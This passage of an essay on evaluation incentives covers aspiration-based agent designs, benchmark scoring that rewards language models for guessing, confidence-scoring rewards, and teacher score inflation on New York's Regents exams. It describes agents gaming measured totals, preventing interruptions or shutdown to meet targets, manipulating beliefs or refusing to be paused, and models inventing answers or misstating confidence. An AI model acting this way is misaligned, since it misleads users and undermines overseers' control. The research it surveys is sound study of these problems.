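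The guarantee holds only if the agent can reach the target and its model of the world is correct. If the bus actually arrives too late half the time, the butler that takes it will average about 1.9 apples. The guarantee also applies to the measured total, so a butler that can alter the apple count can hit the target without buying anything, much as gamed work could reach the cap at ten.

### Using the remaining freedom

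Usually only one policy, or a few similar ones, can maximize a measure, while many can hit a target. The designers want the agent to use this freedom to choose a safer policy. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) extends the algorithm to several measurements and to ranges of acceptable values. For example, an agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit and pay at most €1 for each.

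Dima and colleagues suggest several criteria for choosing among the acceptable actions. The agent could prefer steadier totals, which would count against gambles like the one-in-a-million chance of paperclips. It could stay close to a default policy learned from people. It could also avoid situations where it could make the world very unpredictable, by malfunction or on purpose. They advise against strictly minimizing any of these risks, since that would bring optimization back. Instead, they recommend that the agent choose at random, giving higher probabilities to actions that look safer.

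Simple criteria for moderation can fail to produce moderate behavior. In one example, an agent needs 14 apples by the end of a week and can pick at most six a day. When told to keep its target near the middle of the feasible range, it picks six on each of the first two days, two on the third and none after that. When told to keep each day's harvest small, it picks none for four days, then two, six and six. Picking two a day would be more moderate than either, but both criteria look only one step ahead.

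An exact target also only partly answers Armstrong. An agent that permanently turned itself into an apple maximizer would bring home too many apples, so it has a reason not to. But it could build a maximizer with probability 5/12 and otherwise stay at home, which would bring in the right number of apples on average. The added safety criteria would have to prevent this. *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction* acknowledges that an agent might get others to maximize for it, but treats the problem as outside the project's scope.

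### Experiments with learning and planning

The project began with agents that learn by trial and error. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* (2023) adapted DQN, the method behind the programs that learned to play Atari games, and tested the adapted version on a repeated slot-machine task and two small grid worlds, a boat race and an empty grid with an exit.

At each step, the first version aimed for a fixed fraction of the way from the worst available action to the best, with no target for the total reward. On the slot machines, the total rose in proportion to this fraction. In the boat race, it rose roughly with the square of the fraction, so aiming halfway would earn about a quarter of the maximum. A designer therefore couldn't choose a fraction and know what total to expect.

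The second version passed a target from step to step, much as the butler does, but had to learn the ranges from experience. This is harder than learning to maximize. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 6, but the agent estimates them at 5 and 3. A maximizer still picks the better one. An agent with a target of 4 chooses each action half the time and averages 8. Early in training, the agents underestimated their rewards in this way, so they began each episode by maximizing and overshot their targets. Later in training, they learned to compensate by avoiding rewards towards the end of the episode.

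A cruder method, which subtracts each reward from the remaining target, gave more stable results, although it can't guarantee the right average. With ten times as much training, passing down a rescaled target did as well as the cruder method on the slot machines and in the boat race, but it still did poorly on the empty grid.

Heitzig then switched to agents that plan with a ready-made model of the world, which worked much better, according to the project. The mathematical guarantee applies to these agents, but the design also requires a fixed decision rule, separate from the world model. A single large neural network that chooses its own actions, such as a language model, doesn't fit this design.

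Dima and colleagues tested one part of the planning algorithm numerically, in random tree-shaped environments with two actions at each step. The computation needed to find suitable reference policies appeared to grow only in proportion to the number of measurements. Neither these tests nor the learning experiments, which measured how closely agents hit their targets, compared the harm done by target-seeking agents with the harm done by maximizers, so the case for a safety benefit is still theoretical.

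Heitzig's later work returns to a form of maximization. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes an agent that tries both to increase people's power to pursue their own goals and to distribute that power fairly. Because the maximization is "soft", the agent is more likely to choose better actions but doesn't always do so. After a grid-world experiment, the paper suggests that this approach might be safer than maximizing an ordinary reward. It also warns that such an agent might manipulate people's beliefs or sometimes refuse to let them pause it, and calls for tests with real people in large environments. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) repeats these warnings and presents the approach's safety as a hypothesis.

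### When a modest target is still too much

Critics of aspiration-based designs object that conflicting goals cause more trouble than maximization does. An agent that needs only a few trillion paperclips could still come into deadly conflict with humanity. People who learned of its goal would try to shut it down, and taking away their power to interfere might be the agent's surest way to reach its target.

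An agent that aims for an exact average has one less motive to resist being stopped. Suppose its target is an average of 90 units, and people stop it one time in ten before it has delivered anything. It can still reach the target by delivering 100 units whenever nobody stops it. An agent that maximizes its chance of delivering at least 90 units, however, would gain by preventing the interruptions. But the averaging agent's target gives it no reason to prefer cooperating, and if it can't deliver more than 90 units at a time, it can reach the target only by preventing every interruption.

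The designers agree that conflicting goals are a severe problem, and say that non-maximizing agents may be necessary for safety but are not sufficient. In their view, an AI system's goals come from the people who give it tasks, so the conflict is ultimately between people. The system should reject a request for a trillion paperclips because making them would probably interfere with what others want. For the most powerful systems, they suggest that a human jury approve each plan. They also want safety criteria that limit how much power the agent acquires.

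This answer depends on someone recognizing the conflict in advance. The conflict is easy to recognize with a trillion paperclips, but harder with an order for 100 generators, which may be harmless in most weeks but deprive a hospital of backup power during a shortage.

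## Pass marks and right-or-wrong grades that create bad incentives

In most of the cases so far, an evaluator discarded information to remove a bad incentive and lost some accuracy as a result. Discarding information can also create a bad incentive. If an evaluator gives two different results the same score, agents have no reason to avoid the worse one. And when nearly identical results get very different scores, agents have a strong reason to cross the line between them by any means available.

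### Why a language model should guess

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. The researchers blame such answers partly on how developers test models. On most tests, a right answer scores 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score 0. A random guess at a birthday is right about once in 365 times, so on average it scores slightly more than admitting ignorance. Outcome-only rewards, which protect reasoning models from padding their solutions, also favor guessing over admitting ignorance.

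Suppose models A and B each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. Model A says "I don't know" to the other 40, while model B guesses and gets 4 of them right.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 64 |
| 1 | 60 | 28 |
| 3 | 60 | −44 |

Model B wins if errors cost nothing, although 36 of its answers are false.

The right penalty depends on how sure the evaluator wants a model to be before it answers. If a wrong answer costs k points and the model's answer has a probability c of being right, answering earns

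c − k(1 − c)

on average. This beats the 0 points for "I don't know" only if c is greater than k/(1 + k). To make a model answer only when its confidence exceeds t, the evaluator therefore sets k/(1 + k) equal to t, which gives

k = t/(1 − t).

A threshold of 50% needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 75% needs 3, and a threshold of 90% needs 9. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 for the 75% threshold, but their formula gives 3.)

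Some school exams have long penalized wrong answers, but much less heavily. *Screening Knowledge* (Dasgupta, 2023) describes the most common rule, which deducts 1/(n − 1) points for a wrong answer on a question with n options. With five options the penalty is 1/4, so the threshold for answering is only 20%, the success rate of a blind guess. A student who can rule out a single option has a 25% chance of being right and should guess.

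Most language-model benchmarks don't have even this small penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular ones and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions. The tenth, WildBench, has a language model grade answers from 1 to 10, and under its instructions, saying "I don't know" may score lower than a fair answer with invented facts.

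Kalai and colleagues propose that benchmarks state the confidence threshold and the penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions. If the penalty is hidden, a cautious model does best when the penalty is high and a bold one does best when it is low, so the ranking depends on a number the models can't take into account. Stating the penalty allows one model to do best at every threshold by answering only when it is sure enough. They want to change the main benchmarks because adding a few special tests for invented facts won't help much if models still lose points for caution everywhere else.

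### Training with a penalty for errors

Kalai and colleagues based their argument about benchmarks on incentives and didn't test it by training models. *TruthRL* (2025) reports a more direct test. Models trained with a simple right-or-wrong reward soon almost stopped answering "I don't know", while models that received 1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer kept saying it. A right-or-wrong reward gives 0 to both "I don't know" and false answers, so if a GRPO group contains only these, training can't favour the honest ones.

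*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) uses an adjustable penalty for wrong answers and suggests 1 for homework help and 100 for medical diagnosis, which correspond to confidence thresholds of 50% and about 99%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (2026) varies the reward for "I don't know" instead. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

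However, training with a three-way reward can make a model stop attempting questions before it has learned to answer them, and it doesn't recover. *KARL* (2026) traces this to the start of training, when the model still gets many questions wrong on every attempt. At that stage, most groups of answers that contain an "I don't know" contain no right answer, so "I don't know" is the highest-scoring answer in the group and training makes it more common.

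A smaller penalty doesn't help in these groups if GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, as it usually does. Suppose 12 of 16 answers are wrong and the other 4 are "I don't know". Whether a wrong answer loses 1 point or 0.01, the normalized rewards are 1.73 for each "I don't know" and −0.58 for each wrong answer. The formula for k describes how a fully trained model should behave, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce that behavior.

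### A score for stated confidence

With a penalty, the evaluator has to choose one threshold for everybody. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, instead trained a model to state its confidence in each answer, so that users can decide for themselves how much confidence they need. They scored the stated confidence with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the confidence q and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. A model that says 90% has a Brier score of 0.01 if it is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. The reward is

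correctness − (q − correctness)².

| Answer | Reward at 0% confidence | Reward at 50% confidence | Reward at 100% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | 0.75 | 1 |
| Wrong | 0 | −0.25 | −1 |

If an answer has probability p of being right, the model gets the highest average reward, p², by stating its confidence as p. Since p² increases with p, the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and being honest about how likely that is.

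Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%. Under the combined reward, this trick earns 0, which is less than an honest attempt earns. Some other ways of scoring confidence would still reward the trick. The logarithmic score, for example, has no limit on the penalty for a confident error. If Damani and colleagues had used it in place of the Brier score, a model that was 50% sure would have averaged −0.19 by answering honestly, but 0 by giving a deliberately wrong answer. The trick would also have scored better than honesty at any other confidence below about 65%.

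They trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. They deleted some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. To measure calibration error, they sorted the answers into ten bands by stated confidence, then averaged the gap between confidence and the share of right answers across the bands. A model with no calibration error would be right on 70% of the answers it gave with 70% confidence.

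| Training reward | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA calibration error | Accuracy on six other datasets | Calibration error on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained on correctness alone was wrong 37% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, the same as if it had claimed to be certain of every answer. Adding the Brier score almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by less than one point. When Damani and colleagues trained on maths problems instead, adding the Brier score reduced calibration error from 0.26 to 0.10, with accuracy at 72.7% compared with 72.9% without it.

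Asking the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty helped much less, leaving a calibration error of 0.34 on HotpotQA. Training a second model to predict whether the first was right reduced the error to 0.07, but that requires running two large models. On unfamiliar datasets, the model trained with the combined reward still had a calibration error of 0.21 and sometimes gave high confidence to answers that contradicted each other.

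### How often leading models guess

In November 2025, the testing company Artificial Analysis (2025) launched AA-Omniscience, a test with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. The company argued that tests without a penalty for errors encourage models, and the labs that train them, to attempt every question. It accepted that an attempt that might fail can be useful in other work, such as writing new code.

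The test's main score runs from −100 to 100. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones gets 0, and there is no penalty for declining to answer. A wrong answer therefore lowers the score as much as a right one raises it, so a model raises its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident. The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the answer. The first four figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026), and the last two from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

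| Model | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 59% |

The penalty changes which model looks best. Carbon had a higher main score than Opus 5.5, 54 to 48, but appears to have answered fewer questions correctly. Carbon got 58% right, while Opus 5.5's score and 50% hallucination rate imply that it got about 65% right and 17% wrong.

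A low hallucination rate isn't enough, since a model that refused every question would have a rate of 0%. Carbon guesses more often than Argon, but it also answers more questions correctly, and its main score is 8 points higher.

Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate for OpenAI's models had fallen from 92% in the previous flagship to 51% in GPT-6 Astra, but two months later GPT-6.2 Astra was at 59%. These figures show that a model can be among the best available and still rarely guess, but not how far differences in training rewards explain the gaps between companies.

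At least one prominent ranking now counts guessing against a model. In the October version of its overall Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to not guessing. Kalai and colleagues called for this kind of change, although a developer still gains more in the ranking from most other skills.

### Teachers and the 65-point line

A right-or-wrong grade gives the same score to a false answer and an honest admission of not knowing. With a pass mark, extra points change the result only if they move a student across the mark. Suppose students need 65 points to pass an exam, and a teacher has time to help one of them. The first could go from 40 to 50, the second from 80 to 90 and the third from 62 to 66. Helping the third adds the fewest points, but it is the only choice that changes who passes. A teacher willing to cheat has the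 same reason to focus on the third student, because a few undeserved points wouldn't change whether the other two pass.

Dee, Dobbie and colleagues (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied this kind of cheating in New York's Regents exams, which students have to pass to graduate from high school. Scores run from 0 to 100. Students needed 55 in each of five core subjects for the lowest diploma and 65 for a better one. The state later phased out the lowest diploma for most students. Teachers graded the exams at their own schools, and in maths and science they had to regrade any exam that scored between 60 and 64.

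The researchers had the scores of 1.6 million core exams that New York City students took between 2004 and 2010. Without manipulation, the number of students at each score should change smoothly from one score to the next. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to the scores away from the two pass marks and used it to estimate how many students should have scored near the pass marks. Too few students scored just below the pass marks, and too many scored at or just above them. According to Andrews (2016), students were 5 times as likely to get 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history.

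Dee and colleagues estimate that teachers inflated about 44% of the scores that would have fallen just short of the pass mark, or nearly 6% of all exams. Honest regrading can't explain the pattern, since it would also have lowered some scores, and the increases wouldn't have stopped at the pass mark. Tests for younger students in the same city, which the state graded centrally, showed no jump at their cutoffs.

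After newspapers reported the pattern in early 2011, the state banned regrading. It then ordered teachers to stop grading their own students' exams by 2013. In 2012, New York City tried central grading, in which teachers from other schools grade the exams, at about half of its high schools. The table shows the share of scores just below 65 that teachers inflated.

| June exams | Schools that joined the 2012 trial | Other schools |
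|---|---|---|
| 2010, old rules | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, no regrading | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central grading in trial schools | 0.4% | 12% |
| 2013, central grading everywhere | About 0% | About 0% |

Manipulation disappeared even though the pass mark stayed at 65 and reaching it was as valuable to students as before. Dee and colleagues can't say whether central grading would have been enough by itself, because the ban on regrading came first.

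Teachers' own rewards seem to explain little of the inflation. In 2001 and 2002, before schools faced official ratings that depended on these exams, teachers inflated about 60% of the scores just below the cutoffs, compared with 42% afterward. In an experiment that paid some schools bonuses based partly on exam results, teachers inflated 41% of such scores at the bonus schools and 44% at the others. Dee and colleagues conclude that many teachers wanted to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing.

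An inflated score raised a student's chance of graduating by about 17 percentage points but lowered the chance of meeting the requirements for an advanced diploma by about 10. When the inflation stopped, the first-time pass rate for students near the pass mark fell by 27 points. Many of these students studied more and retook the exam, so after two years the pass rate was only 11 points lower, and more students had scored at least 75. Dee and colleagues think inflated scores had let some students move on without learning the basics they needed for advanced courses.

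### Moving the line or adding more lines

Moving a pass mark mostly moves the manipulation to the new mark. As fewer students needed 55 to graduate, manipulation shrank at 55 and grew at 65. A new mark helps if fewer students score close to it. The figures for 2004 to 2010 imply that about 13% of exams fell within reach of one of the two marks, and a mark with half as many students nearby would give teachers half as many chances to cheat. But it would also change which students pass, and the mark that best prevents cheating may not separate students who know the material from those who don't very well.

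Using several bands makes each cutoff less important. Suppose a pass is worth 12 points to an agent, and the agent will fake the last few marks only for a reward of more than 5 points. Everybody just below a single cutoff will fake, but nobody will if there are four cutoffs worth 3 points each. If agents will fake for anything over 1 point, however, they will do so at all four cutoffs, and more agents will be close enough to one to try. In New York, some colleges and school programmes also used scores of 75 and 85 as cutoffs, and Dee and colleagues saw only a little manipulation there, as one would expect if less depended on them. With very many bands, the reward is nearly proportional to the score, so the jumps disappear. But agents again have some reason to inflate every score, which evaluators often choose a coarse scale to prevent.

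An evaluator can also restore only the information that is hard to fake. Regents teachers could award an extra essay point as a matter of judgement, but to raise a multiple-choice score they had to change a student's answer. Manipulation was somewhat less common in maths and science, where multiple-choice questions counted for more, although other differences between the subjects could explain this. In one 2001 chemistry exam with only multiple-choice questions, scores still jumped at the pass marks, but much less than in similar exams. A school system could therefore use exact scores for the multiple-choice part and broad bands for the essays. If it can afford central grading, it can make the essay marks hard to fake too.

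A model can state any confidence it likes, but the Brier score penalizes exaggeration. If a correct answer earns one point and the Brier penalty is subtracted, a model that is 60% sure averages 0.36 by saying so and 0.20 by claiming 100%. This works only if the evaluator can reliably tell whether the answer is right. If the checking were done by a reward model that scores confident answers higher, the Brier score would encourage overconfidence.

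### When a true-or-false test is best

Dasgupta's paper gives a theoretical argument for coarse grades. A tester who wants to pass good candidates and fail bad ones tests each candidate on one true-or-false statement. The tester could ask for an exact probability and score it with any rule under which candidates do best by answering honestly. Even so, an optimal test needs only the answers "true", "false" and sometimes "unsure".

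Right-or-wrong grading creates a bad incentive when one answer is likely from the start. Suppose everybody starts out 80% sure that a statement is true. The tester wants only candidates who end up more than 80% sure to answer "true", but somebody who ends up 70% sure will also answer "true", because it is still more likely to be right. The tester can prevent this by giving a correct "true" only a quarter of the credit for a correct "false". A candidate who is 80% sure then expects 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 from "true" and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 from "false", and anybody less sure does better with "false".

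If the tester can also choose the topic, it is best to pick one without an obvious answer. Dasgupta proves that a plain true-or-false test is then optimal, whatever the tester is looking for and however candidates acquire their knowledge. If the topic is fixed, partial credit for "unsure" can be better when good candidates are much more likely than bad ones to have learned the truth and much less likely to have been misled, but both are about equally likely to have learned nothing. Being unsure then reveals little about a candidate, so the tester shouldn't reward or punish it strongly.

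The result assumes that the candidate cares only about passing and that the tester sticks to the announced rule and can check the answer exactly. It also takes the candidate's knowledge as given, so the test can't change what candidates learn or how they behave afterwards. The tester uses the answer only to judge the candidate, which is roughly how school exams work. The College Board dropped penalties for wrong answers from its Advanced Placement exams in 2011 and announced in 2014 that it would drop them from the SAT too. Dasgupta writes that most people think such changes make exams fairer.

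These assumptions fit language models much less well. Developers train models to do well under the grading rule, so the rule affects how the models answer users. A wrong guess in an exam misleads nobody, but a user who asks a model about a drug dose may act on a wrong answer.
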